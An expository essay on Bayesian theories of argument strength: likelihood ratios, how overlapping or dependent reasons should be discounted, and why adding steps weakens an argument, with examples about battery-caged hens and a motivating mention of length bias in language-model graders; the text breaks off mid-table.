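# When a More Elaborate Argument Deserves More Credence: Bayesian Accounts and the Case of Length Bias in Language Models

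## What makes an argument strong on the Bayesian view?

In Bayesian argumentation theory, a reason offered for a claim counts as evidence for that claim, and the strength of the argument is how much the reason should change a reader's degree of belief. The theory uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Philosophers of science had long used the rule to study how experiments support hypotheses, and since the early 2000s psychologists and philosophers have extended it to everyday arguments. It can help settle how much more a reader should believe a claim when someone defends it at greater length. The same problem arises when language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce and judge writing) grade arguments, because they may favour the longer one just for its length.

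Take the claim that it is wrong to keep laying hens in battery cages. A writer might defend it in forty words:

> Keeping laying hens in battery cages is wrong. Hens can suffer, and a hen that cannot walk, perch or dust-bathe suffers for most of her life. Cheaper eggs are too small a benefit to justify that much suffering.

Another writer defends the same claim in four hundred words. Whether her version deserves more belief depends on what the extra 360 words contain. She may bring new reasons, for example that crowded sheds spread disease to people. She may support the reasons already given, for example by describing experiments on how hard a hen will push to reach a perch. She may answer an objection, such as that hens in free-range flocks peck one another to death. Or she may make the same points again in more words. The term elaboration covers all four. They can look similar on the page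 because each makes the text longer, but not all of them give the reader new grounds for belief, and working out how much each one gives takes a little arithmetic.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Odds carry the same information in another notation: one divides the credence in the claim by the credence in its negation. A credence of 0.5 becomes odds of 1, and a credence of 0.8 becomes odds of 4. To go back, one divides the odds by one plus the odds. Hahn and Hornikx (2016), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, use this notation to show what evidence does to belief:

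P(C | e) / P(not-C | e) = [P(e | C) / P(e | not-C)] × [P(C) / P(not-C)]

C is the claim, e is the evidence, and the upright bar means "given". The last fraction is the prior odds, which the reader held before seeing the evidence, and the fraction on the left is the posterior odds, which she should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio between them is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

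Hahn and Hornikx illustrate this with the claim that London is a tourist destination. Crowds with cameras are far more probable in a city that tourists visit than in one they avoid, so seeing them should raise one's credence in the claim. Cars with four wheels are also very probable if London is a tourist destination, but they are just as probable if it isn't, so seeing them is no evidence for the claim.

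Now suppose that a reader has a credence of 0.5 that battery cages are wrong, and that she meets one reason of a kind that is right 65% of the time. If the claim is true, a reason of this kind favours it in 65 cases out of 100; if the claim is false, a reason of this kind favours it, misleadingly, in 35. The likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Her prior odds were 1, her posterior odds are 1.86, and her credence should now be 1.86/2.86, which is 0.65. (The example takes for granted that a moral claim can be true or false, and that reasons can point towards the truth about it more often than chance would. Neither assumption is innocent.)

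Multiplying odds gets clumsy once there are several reasons, and logarithms remove the difficulty. A logarithm is an exponent, and to multiply powers of the same number one adds their exponents: 100 × 1,000 is 10² × 10³, or 10⁵. Taking logarithms of both sides of Bayes' rule therefore turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The logarithm of the odds goes by the name of log-odds. On this scale a credence of 0.5 sits at zero, belief lies above it and disbelief below. With natural logarithms, the reason in the example is worth 0.62, and an equally reliable reason on the other side is worth −0.62 and exactly cancels it. What the reason is worth does not depend on where the reader began, though the change in her credence does:

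| Credence before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −2.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.77 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.82 | 0.94 |

Each row shows the same step of about 0.62, which moves the undecided reader by fifteen percentage points and the near-convinced and near-hostile readers by about four each.

Two reasons add up in this simple way only if they are conditionally independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the claim was true, learning one reason would not change the probability of the other. A finding about hens' bones and a finding about disease in farm workers might meet this condition. Two paragraphs that rest on the same perch experiment do not, because someone who has read one can partly predict the other.

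### Content instead of form

For a long time, the standard account of bad arguments held that the fault lay in their form. An argument is valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. On the old account, a fallacy was an argument that people mistook for a valid one. Korb (2003), in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy*, credits the philosopher Charles Hamblin, author of *Fallacies* (1970), with an influential attack on the idea that a good argument is simply a sound one. One problem with that idea is that few arguments meet the standard. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, gives the example of someone who hears an engine running and concludes that somebody is in the car. The inference is invalid, because the car could be empty, but it is perfectly reasonable.

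In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford showed that three textbook fallacies each have the same structure as arguments that people widely accept. The fault therefore had to lie in the content of the textbook examples. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) presented a general Bayesian theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content, together with experiments on whether people's judgments respond to the factors that matter in the theory.

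The argument from ignorance shows how the replacement works. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument. "This drug is safe, because no side effects appeared in clinical trials" is a decent one, and it has the same shape. The difference shows up in the likelihood ratio. Nobody has a good test for ghosts, so the lack of a disproof is about as probable in a world without ghosts as in a world with them, and the ratio stays close to 1. A dangerous drug, on the other hand, would probably have caused visible harm in a proper trial, so a clean result is a good deal more probable if the drug is safe. Hahn takes the case to its limit: if nobody has run a trial, "no side effects" is worth nothing, because the absence was certain either way. (In experiments people do rate such arguments roughly as the theory would have them.)

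"God exists, because God exists" is valid, since a statement follows from itself, but it does not raise the reader's credence, because she can grant the premise only as far as she already accepts the conclusion. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, compare two subtler circular arguments. One is that God exists because the Bible says so and the Bible is the word of God. The other is that electrons exist because there are three-centimetre tracks in a cloud chamber and such tracks are the signature of electrons. Both rely on an interpretation that presupposes the conclusion, but in each case the observation can still raise credence. The Bible's text raises it very little, because there are many other plausible explanations for what the book says. The tracks raise it more because they have fewer rival explanations.

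Repeating a reason therefore does not strengthen an argument. Once a reader has understood the point about perches, the same writer is just as likely to restate it whether or not battery cages are wrong. The restatement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the log-odds, however well written it is. A reader who missed the point in the forty-word version may well change her credence after reading the long one, but then the long version has given her the reason for the first time.

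Slippery slope arguments usually conclude that someone should or should not do something, so Hahn and Oaksford analyse them with decision theory, which considers both how probable an outcome is and how much it matters. They ask the reader to suppose that legalising cannabis is equally likely to increase heroin use and to increase listening to reggae. The heroin argument against legalisation is still much stronger, because people care more about heroin use. A likelihood ratio alone does not include how much an outcome matters. Many moral arguments also depend on consequences, so the ratio measures support for a claim of fact more directly than support for a choice.

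Hahn and Oaksford also distinguish a reader's final credence from how much the argument changed it, two quantities that people often conflate when they call an argument "convincing". They call the degree of change the force of the argument, and the likelihood ratio measures it. Every row of the table above contains the same argument with the same force, but the final credences range from 0.09 to 0.94. Two people can therefore agree about how strong an argument is and still disagree widely about its conclusion. If they disagree about its strength, Hahn and Oaksford hold, different priors cannot fully explain the disagreement, and they must also assign different likelihood ratios. A reader's final credence is therefore poor evidence of an argument's strength, since a reader at 0.94 after four hundred words on hens may have started at 0.90.

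### Objections and replies

Corner and Hahn (2013), in *Normative theories of argumentation*, examine what makes any rule of reasoning binding and conclude that the Bayesian approach supplies solid principles. The oldest defence of the approach concerns bets. Suppose that either A hit B or B hit A, and that someone has a credence of 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second. If she bets in line with her credences, she will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if A did it and $5 for a ticket worth $10 if B did, so she will spend $11 and be certain to get back only $10. Hahn adds that if we measure error by the squared distance between credence and truth, coherent credences and updating by Bayes' rule minimise error. Hahn grants that these defences are limited, since probability theory, like logic, constrains how beliefs fit together but cannot certify the premises.

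The most familiar complaint is that the result depends on the reader's prior, so somebody has to say what that prior should be, and ignorance is hard to express as a number. Hahn and Oaksford discuss an urn that holds white and coloured balls in unknown proportion. Half the coloured balls are red and half are blue. A person who knows nothing more might give white a probability of one half (white or coloured) or one third (white, red or blue). Hahn and Oaksford reply that total ignorance is impossible, since any belief about one description of the urn commits a person to beliefs about the others. They add that the choice of prior soon stops mattering, because a person's estimate approaches the true proportion from either starting point as she draws balls. The exceptions are priors of 0 and 1, which no evidence can shift.

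That reply works well for urns. Moral disputes offer little that resembles repeated draws, and Hahn and Oaksford accept that priors will go on mattering where evidence is scarce. They regard this as a merit, because audiences differ. The argument that abortion is wrong because it kills a living human being may be adequate for someone who already believes that a fetus is one, but it is weak for someone who does not. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a preprint on legal proof, proposes a more practical approach for law, where judges and juries must reach a verdict. In many cases, they would start from prior odds of 1 and bring in background information as evidence, through the likelihood. This makes the starting point easier to inspect, though somebody still has to judge how much the background information is worth.

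Two readers with the same prior on a claim can reasonably differ about the strength of an argument for it, because a claim can be false in more than one way and the likelihood ratio depends on how a reader spreads her doubt over the alternatives. Imagine two readers who both have a credence of 0.5 that battery cages are wrong. One doubts it because she suspects that hens barely suffer, the other because he suspects that their suffering doesn't count. For the first reader, the news that hens will push hard to reach a perch is much less probable if the claim is false, so her likelihood ratio is well above 1. For the second, the news is about as probable either way, so his ratio is close to 1. Hahn and Oaksford's theory has room for this, since these readers disagree about something other than their prior on the claim, but it follows that the likelihood ratio of a moral argument is always relative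 to a reader or a kind of reader.

Others doubt that people have numerical credences at all. Douglas Walton and Robert Ennis, two theorists of informal argument, objected that numbers require a precision that is rarely available. Hahn and Oaksford answer that a measurement can be as coarse as the purpose allows. A table's length, for example, rarely needs to be measured to the hundredth of a centimetre. A reader can use intervals or restrict herself to five values, say 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and then check whether the conclusion still holds when the numbers change. In the hen example, if the reliability of the reason is anywhere from 55% to 75%, a reader who began at 0.2 should end between about 0.23 and 0.43. That range is wide, but all of it is below one half, which may be all she wanted to know. Hahn and Hornikx add that people may find it easier to judge a ratio ("about twice as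 likely if it's true") than either of the probabilities in it.

There is some evidence that people hold something like these probabilities. Hahn, Harris and Oaksford (2013), in *Rational argument, rational inference*, describe an experiment by Harris, Hsu and Madsen in which participants read five dialogues. In four, a speaker called a policy bad because Hitler had had the same policy, and in the fifth, a speaker called a film unsuitable for children because Hitler had liked it. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be, then estimated what proportion of good and of bad policies Hitler had been responsible for. Bayes' rule, applied to those estimates with no adjustable parameters, accounted for 92% of the variation in conviction across the topics. But this result concerns group averages over five topics, and it leaves open whether any individual participant reasons with credences.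 The theory doesn't require that, because it is a standard for how far beliefs should move and can be correct even if nobody meets it.

Walton also objected that a claim and its negation can both be plausible on the same facts. A small man accuses a large man of assault and points out that he would never have attacked someone so much stronger. The large man replies that he would hardly have attacked so small a man in front of witnesses. Hahn and Oaksford answer that, in Bayesian terms, this is ordinary conflicting evidence. The first argument raises the log-odds that the large man was the attacker, the second lowers them, and a court that has heard both must still reach a single view. It has become more plausible that one man hit the other, as opposed to there having been no fight, and probability theory allows for that without any new kind of reasoning.

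The chief rivals to the Bayesian standard are procedural. In pragma-dialectics, the school founded by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, an argument is a move in a discussion and goes wrong by breaking the discussion's rules. For example, speakers must defend a claim when challenged and must not prevent the other side from speaking. On this view the ghost argument is a fallacy because the speaker illegitimately shifts the burden of proof. Hahn objects that the ghost argument looks weak even to someone who reads it outside any discussion, and that the drug argument has the same form without the defect. The charge of shifting the burden presupposes that the argument is poor, so it cannot explain why. Structural schemes face a similar problem. The preprint *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a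 speaker who denies that a book is in the library because the moon is made of cheese. A diagram of the exchange would still record this as a counter-argument.

Checklists do little better. Walton drew up six critical questions for an appeal to expert opinion, including whether the expert is biased. Hahn and Hornikx ask what a listener should conclude if the speaker has answered all six, or only five, or if someone thinks of a relevant seventh. A listener can't tell from the list, because it contains no way of weighing one reply against another. The Bayesian treatment of sources handles bias through the likelihood ratio, since a biased expert would make much the same claim whether or not it was true. Procedural rules are still useful. Hahn and Oaksford regard them as complementary to Bayesian norms, and point out that a rule against silencing opponents also helps readers reach the truth, because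 if one side is shut out, readers may never see the strongest argument.

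## How much should each further reason add?

A reader can simply add up each reason's contribution to the log-odds only when the reasons are conditionally independent, and in real arguments they seldom are. Three paragraphs of the four-hundred-word case against battery cages might describe how hens behave, and all three might rely on the same few experiments. Bayes' rule handles this without modification, provided that the reader judges each new reason in light of the earlier ones.

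### The second reason, given the first

The chance of drawing two aces from a pack is the chance that the first card is an ace, times the chance that the second is an ace given that the first was. Reasons work the same way. If the claim C is true, the probability that the reader meets both e₁ and e₂ is P(e₁ | C) × P(e₂ | C, e₁), where the comma means "and". If C is false, it is P(e₁ | not-C) × P(e₂ | not-C, e₁). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the pair:

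P(e₁, e₂ | C) / P(e₁, e₂ | not-C) = [P(e₁ | C) / P(e₁ | not-C)] × [P(e₂ | C, e₁) / P(e₂ | not-C, e₁)]

This is the chain rule for likelihood ratios. The last fraction is what e₂ adds, and it differs from the ratio e₂ would have on its own because the reader already accepts e₁. A third reason adds its ratio given the first two, and so on.

If the reasons that are right 65% of the time are conditionally independent, the second and third each have the same ratio as the first, 1.86. The reader's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.65 after the first reason, 0.775 after the second and 0.865 after the third. A copy of the first reason, like any restatement, has a ratio of 1, so her credence stays at 0.65 however many copies she reads.

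### Three reports from one source

Most pairs of reasons fall between these extremes. A model by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, a preprint, makes the territory between them exact. (They built it to score language models, which varied from near-perfect to poor.)

In the model a claim is either true or false. A source, which one can picture as a single experiment, gives a reading of the claim, and the reading is correct with probability a. Several reports then pass the reading on. Each report garbles it, turning a yes into a no or a no into a yes, with probability e, independently of the others. The reader sees only the reports. A report can be right because the source was right and the report faithful, or because the source was wrong and the report accidentally reversed the mistake, so its reliability is

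r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Shao and colleagues hold r at 0.65 and vary how much of the error comes from the source and how much from the reporting. If the source is infallible and each report garbles it 35% of the time, the reports err independently. If the source is right 65% of the time and no report garbles it, the reports are copies that share every mistake. The dependence level is the correlation between one report's being right and another's, and it runs from 0 in the first case to 1 in the second.

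At a dependence level of 0.3, the source is right with probability 0.749 and each report garbles it with probability 0.199. Suppose that the first report favours the claim. If the claim is true, the second report will favour it too with probability 0.755, up from 0.65. If the claim is false, the first report was mistaken, and more often than not the mistake came from the source, so the second report is likely to repeat it. Its probability of favouring the claim is now 0.545, up from 0.35. The second report therefore has a ratio of 0.755/0.545, or 1.39, where an independent one would have 1.86. In log-odds it adds 0.33 instead of 0.62, which makes it worth 0.527 of an independent report. (There is a short cut for the second report: dependence moves each probability towards 1 by that fraction of the remaining distance, so 0.65 becomes 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35.)

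The results below cover the four dependence levels for a reader who starts at a credence of 0.5 and receives three reports that all favour the claim. Small mismatches in the last digit are due to rounding.

| Dependence level | Source is right | Report garbles it | Second report adds | Third report adds | Three are worth | Credence after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.865 |
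| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.650 |

The "worth" column gives the effective number of reasons, which is the number of independent reasons that would carry the same weight as the overlapping ones. Raising dependence from 0 to 0.3 lowers the reader's credence by twelve percentage points, and going from 0.3 all the way to perfect copying lowers it by only nine more. A reader who knows only that the level is between 0.3 and 0.6 can therefore still settle on a credence of about 0.7. The discount also depends little on how reliable the reports are. When Shao and colleagues raise the reliability to 0.70, the second report is worth 0.516 at a dependence level of 0.3 and 0.237 at 0.6.

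If one report from a source favours the claim and another opposes it, the two cancel exactly at every dependence level below 1, because one of them has garbled the reading and that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. If two reports favour the claim and one opposes it, the three together are worth exactly one report, as they would be if they were independent. Overlap therefore weakens agreement but not dissent. At a dependence level of 0.3, a reader who has heard two reports in favour should move by 0.176 of a report if the third agrees, and by three times as much in the other direction if it disagrees.

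Few readers will do this arithmetic, but the model can also be used to measure the error of simpler rules. Shao and colleagues took cases with two sources and three reports from each, and calculated the average squared difference between each rule's credence and the exact one. The square root of that average gives a typical error. Counting every report in full is exact when the reports are independent, but the typical error is about ten percentage points at a dependence level of 0.3 and fourteen at 0.6. Giving each source one vote, according to the majority of its reports, reduces those errors to about seven points and three and a half, but produces an error of about fourteen points when the reports are independent. Taking only the earliest report from each source does worse than the majority vote at every level below 1, because the earliest report may be the garbled one. Counting each source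 once is therefore a decent rule when the overlap is substantial, but a reader who follows it should still look at everything that came from the source.

### The ceiling

If one source keeps issuing reports that all agree, they eventually leave no doubt about what the source's reading was, but the reading may still be wrong. The reader's credence therefore can never exceed the source's reliability, which is 0.749 at a dependence level of 0.3 and 0.688 at 0.6. These limits are equivalent to 1.77 and 1.28 independent reports. At a dependence level of 0.6, three reports already bring her within a tenth of a percentage point of the limit.

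*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a preprint on groups of AI agents, states the general principle that processing evidence can bring out information it contains but cannot add any. Bara also cites a 2004 jury model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. Condorcet's classical theorem holds that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as a jury of independent, moderately competent voters grows. In Dietrich and List's model, the jurors all see the same evidence, and this guarantee can fail because that evidence may mislead even the best of them.

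An older formula covers estimates of a quantity, such as next year's sales, instead of yes-or-no reports. It comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and the derivation takes a few lines. Let k sources estimate the same quantity, with errors that follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), have the same variance v, and correlate with one another to degree ρ. Adding up the errors gives k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv. The average of the k estimates therefore has an error variance of v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would do as well:

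n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand sources are worth less than three and a third. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". Here is the formula beside the yes-or-no model, for reports that all agree:

| Number of reports | Formula, ρ = 0.3 | Yes-or-no, level 0.3 | Formula, ρ = 0.6 | Yes-or-no, level 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
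| 2 | 1.54 | 1.53 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.77 | 1.56 | 1.28 |
| No limit | 3.33 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.28 |

The two models agree closely for two reasons but diverge as more are added. Three or four yes-or-no reports are enough to reveal what a source's reading was, so further reports add nothing. The individual errors in numerical estimates average out slowly, so each further estimate still makes the average a little more precise. For an ordinary argument with three or four reasons, the level of dependence the reader assumes matters more than the model she uses. Neither model was designed for prose, and the formula assumes that every source is equally good and every pair equally correlated.

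In Bara's version, each estimate contains an error inherited from the shared source and an error its reporter makes in reading that source. If the reading errors are independent, averaging removes them and leaves the inherited error, and ρ is the inherited share of the total variance. Reporters may also misread the source in the same way, which lowers the ceiling further. Bara measured this with a small language model that read invented company memos many times. The shared memo accounted for about a third of the variance, which would allow the model's reports to be worth up to three independent ones. But the model's misreadings also correlated with one another at about 0.72, which lowers the ceiling to roughly 1.2. A human writer who draws four reasons from the same study faces a similar problem, because anything she misunderstood in it will probably affect all four.

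Correlations between human experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. It also lists correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If the *Time* figure held for the forecasters' errors, all thirteen would be worth 1.6 independent forecasters. That may be too low, because the formula uses the correlation between errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so their forecasts can correlate more strongly than their errors do. A low correlation is not good in itself, since in Broomell and Budescu's model the correlation also falls as experts become less reliable and differ at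 random.

When a writer has room for only one more reason, its overlap with the reasons already given can matter more than its strength. A writer who has given one reason that is right 65% of the time could add a second, equally good one with a dependence level of 0.3, or an independent one that is right only 60% of the time. The overlapping reason adds 0.33 to the log-odds, and the independent one adds 0.41. Broomell and Budescu report a similar result by Robin Hogarth (1978) on choosing advisers, where it can be better to pick someone who lowers the group's average correlation than the person with the best individual record.

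### How overlap looks on the page

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein mentions someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. His mistake is obvious because the copies look identical. Repetition in an argument is harder to spot because the repeated reason usually has a new opening sentence and a different example. The reader has to ask whether the second reason would probably be misleading if the first turned out to be.

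Sometimes two reasons share a source. A paragraph on how hard hens push to reach a perch and another on the "strong preference for perching found by welfare scientists" may both describe one experiment. The second can still add support. If it adds that the researchers tested many birds of several breeds, the reader has reason to trust the experiment more. But both paragraphs lose their support if somebody finds that the hens were pushing to reach food behind the perch.

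Reasons from separate sources can still depend on the same premise. Separate observations establish that caged hens cannot perch and that they cannot dust-bathe. But as reasons why cages are wrong, both facts may depend on the premise that frustrating a hen's urges makes her suffer. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.8 in this premise, and would have a credence of only 0.2 that cages are wrong if it were false. However many frustrated urges the writer lists, the reader's credence that cages are wrong cannot exceed 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, unless one of the facts also supports the premise. After a few such facts, the writer would do better to argue for the premise.

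One reason may imply another. "Inspectors found hens with broken bones on forty of fifty cage farms" implies "inspectors found hens with broken bones on some cage farms". A reader who has read the detailed statement learns nothing from the vague one, but the detailed statement still adds something for a reader who has read only the vague one. By the chain rule, the two statements add the same total in either order, but how much each adds depends on what the reader has already read.

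Readers often cannot tell from an argument's wording how much its reasons overlap. Bara contrasts two sets of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one set, the first analyst has examined the audited accounts, the second has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, the analysts offer different, detailed arguments that all derive from the same credit-rating report. The written arguments may not show which set is which. Independent reasons can also seem to overlap, because investigators who separately find the same thing may describe it in nearly the same words.

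Bara proves the point for the simplest case, two identical reports that are each right 70% of the time. A reader who began at 0.5 should be at 0.700 if the second report is a copy and at 0.845 if it is independent. If she doesn't know which it is, any single number she chooses will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. She can still use the chain rule, which puts her at 0.753 if she gives copying an even chance. This is below the midpoint of the two answers because copies agree more often than independent reports do, so the agreement is evidence of copying. Shao and colleagues' model gives exactly the same result for a pair of reports at a dependence level of 0.5. For two reports, the probability that the second merely repeats the first plays the same role as the dependence level, and it is much easier to estimate from a footnote.

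Separate footnotes do not prove that sources are independent, though. Bara notes that different datasets can sample the same population, and that documents with no visible connection can have an unrecorded common origin. Two studies of hens from different universities may have used the same commercial breed. Spiekermann and Dietrich (2013) try to sort out such cases in *Independent Opinions?*, published in *Mind*, by distinguishing four notions of independence between opinions. Which notion applies depends on what evidence people have in common and who influences whom.

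### Reasons that need each other

A reason can depend on an earlier one without being redundant. In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson (2001) draws partly on C. S. Peirce and calls two pieces of evidence independent regarding a claim when each supports it to the same degree whether or not one already has the other. If the likelihood ratio measures support, this means that e₂ has the same ratio given e₁ as it has alone. Conditional independence guarantees this, but the ratio also stays the same if e₁ raises the probability of e₂ by the same factor whether the claim is true or false.

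The ratio can also rise. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, a preprint by Sevilla (2021), calls arguments independent when the product of their separate effects equals their joint effect. It draws on an older distinction between convergent arguments, which support a conclusion separately, and linked arguments, whose strength depends on one another. In Sevilla's example, a patient has an abnormal chest X-ray and does not have tuberculosis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenth of patients have tuberculosis, whether or not they have lung cancer, that either disease always shows on the X-ray, and that one in twenty patients with neither disease also has an abnormal X-ray. On its own, the absence of tuberculosis is no evidence for or against cancer, so its ratio is 1. Once the X-ray is known to be abnormal, its ratio is 2.9, because it removes the main rival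 explanation.

Arguments in prose contain many such pairs. Suppose hens will work hard to reach a perch, and a certain cage has no perch. Neither fact alone gives much reason to condemn the cage, but the two together give far more. A reader who scores each sentence separately and then discounts for the shared topic will badly undervalue the pair. The discount is justified only when the sentences are likely to share errors, and sentences can share a topic without sharing errors.

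### Is varied evidence always better?

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a claim more than evidence of one kind does. The arithmetic above seems to establish this, since varied sources are less likely to share mistakes. But in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions when a reader doesn't know whether her sources are reliable.

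Their sources are like instruments that either work or do not. A working instrument always gives the correct reading, and a broken one gives a positive reading at random, with some fixed probability, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose an instrument has a 0.2 chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive reading one time in ten. A single positive reading then has probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if it is false, a ratio of 3.5. Positive readings from two separate instruments have a ratio of 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, which raises a reader's credence in the claim from 0.5 to 0.925. But two positive readings from one instrument have probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 if it is false. That ratio is 26, which raises the reader's credence from 0.5 to 0.963.

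The single instrument wins because its second positive reading is also good evidence that the instrument works. A broken instrument would give two positive readings in a row only one time in a hundred, and a working instrument settles whether the claim is true. In this set-up, the second reading has a likelihood ratio of 7.4 given the first, more than double the ratio of the first alone. A single instrument beats two only when the sources are poor, meaning that the chance that an instrument is broken, multiplied by the chance that a broken one gives a negative reading, exceeds one half. If the reader thinks an instrument is at least as likely to work as not, two instruments always beat one.

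It also depends on what broken instruments do. Bovens and Hartmann's model assumes that they answer at random, which *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) identifies as one of two limitations. An unreliable source may instead have a consistent bias, like a scale that always reads heavy. If the numbers stay the same, but one unreliable source in ten always gives a positive answer and the other nine always give a negative one, a single positive answer still has a ratio of 3.5. A second positive answer from the same source now adds nothing, because a source biased towards yes would give the same answer again, while one from a second source still brings the ratio to 12.25. With such biased sources, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds again.

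Claveau also criticizes the model for comparing only full independence with full dependence. When he allows degrees in between, more independence does not always bring more support, even with biased sources. A variation on the same numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two sources are either both reliable or both unreliable, perhaps because one laboratory trained both researchers, but any biases they have are unrelated. Two positive answers from this pair again have a ratio of 26. Shared competence makes their agreement more convincing, because unrelated biases would seldom coincide, whereas shared biases would make it less convincing. In the perch studies, two teams with the same rigorous teacher corroborate each other well, but two teams with the same badly designed apparatus hardly do so at all. Shared bias is the more serious worry for most written arguments, since paragraphs that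 draw on one study inherit its errors.

In another kind of case, the second source reacts to the first. Toby Pilditch, Ulrike Hahn, Norman Fenton and David Lagnado, in *Dependencies in evidential reports* (2020), argue that people who equate dependence with redundancy confuse the structure of a network of sources with what the sources report. A reader can learn more from two dependent sources that contradict each other than from independent ones.

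An inspector who is right 65% of the time reports that a farm breaks the welfare rules. His deputy reads his report before writing her own. She agrees with him 98% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong. Her agreement is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, but her dissent is ten times as probable if he is wrong as if he is right. A reader who began with a credence of 0.5 that the farm breaks the rules should fall to 0.16 after hearing both the accusation and the dissent. Had the deputy worked alone, with the same overall accuracy of about 71%, her dissent would have left the reader at 0.43. She dissents in only about one report in twelve, so she is only occasionally informative. Still, if a campaigner against cages reads the perch studies wanting to believe them and concludes that hens hardly care about perches, that gives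 a reader more reason to doubt that hens care than the same conclusion from an egg producer.

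## Do more steps make an argument stronger or weaker?

A further paragraph in an argument may give another reason for the conclusion, or it may add a step on which the conclusion depends. Here is a short argument made of steps:

> Hens in battery cages cannot perch. A hen that cannot perch is frustrated for most of her life. Frustration on that scale is suffering. Cheaper eggs do not justify so much suffering. So the cages are wrong.

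If any of the first four sentences is false, the argument fails, even if the other three are well supported. The spread of disease in crowded sheds is a separate reason, because it would still count against cages if hens didn't care about perches. To tell a step from a separate reason, a reader can suppose that the sentence is false and check whether the rest still supports the conclusion.

### Multiplying the steps

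Suppose a longer version of this argument has ten steps, and a reader has a credence of 0.95 in each. If the steps are independent, meaning that the truth of some doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 0.60. With twenty steps it is 0.36. Separate reasons can have the opposite effect. Ten conditionally independent reasons, each of a kind that is right only 65% of the time, would raise a reader's credence from 0.5 to 0.998.

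Even if the steps aren't independent, the product is correct when 0.95 is the reader's credence in each step given that all the earlier ones are true. But if she has judged each step on its own, she knows only that the probability of all ten is between 0.50 and 0.95. It can't be lower than 0.50, because the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of each step's chance of failing, which is 0.50. It can't be higher than 0.95, because all ten steps can't be more probable than any one of them. The probability will be near 0.95 if the steps tend to be right or wrong together, for instance because one zoologist vouches for them all.

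The philosopher John Pollock, who built computer models of reasoning, took the top of the range as the conclusion's degree of support. Under his weakest-link principle, the conclusion of a deductive argument has as much support as its least supported premise. Ten steps at 0.95 would then support a conclusion as well as two, so length alone would not weaken an argument. Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* describes and criticises this principle. It points out that in probability theory the weakest premise sets only an upper limit, and that Pollock treated that limit as the actual degree of support so that a program could compute it quickly.

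Pollock also objected that a Bayesian cannot reason from several premises at once, because two claims can each be more probable than the pair. Verheij agrees that they can be, and thinks a theory of argument should allow for it. If one witness accuses one suspect of a crime and a second witness accuses another, each accusation has some support, but the two together may have none.

The probability that every step is true is still not the reader's credence in the conclusion. Cages may be wrong even if this particular argument for saying so breaks down. Her credence therefore has two parts:

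P(C) = P(all steps true) + P(some step false) × P(C | some step false)

The last factor is the fallback, the credence she would have in the conclusion if she found out that the argument had failed. (The formula assumes that the steps, if true, guarantee the conclusion.) With a fallback of 0.3, the ten-step argument gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.72. For independent steps at 0.95 each:

| Steps | All steps true | Credence in the conclusion, fallback 0.3 |
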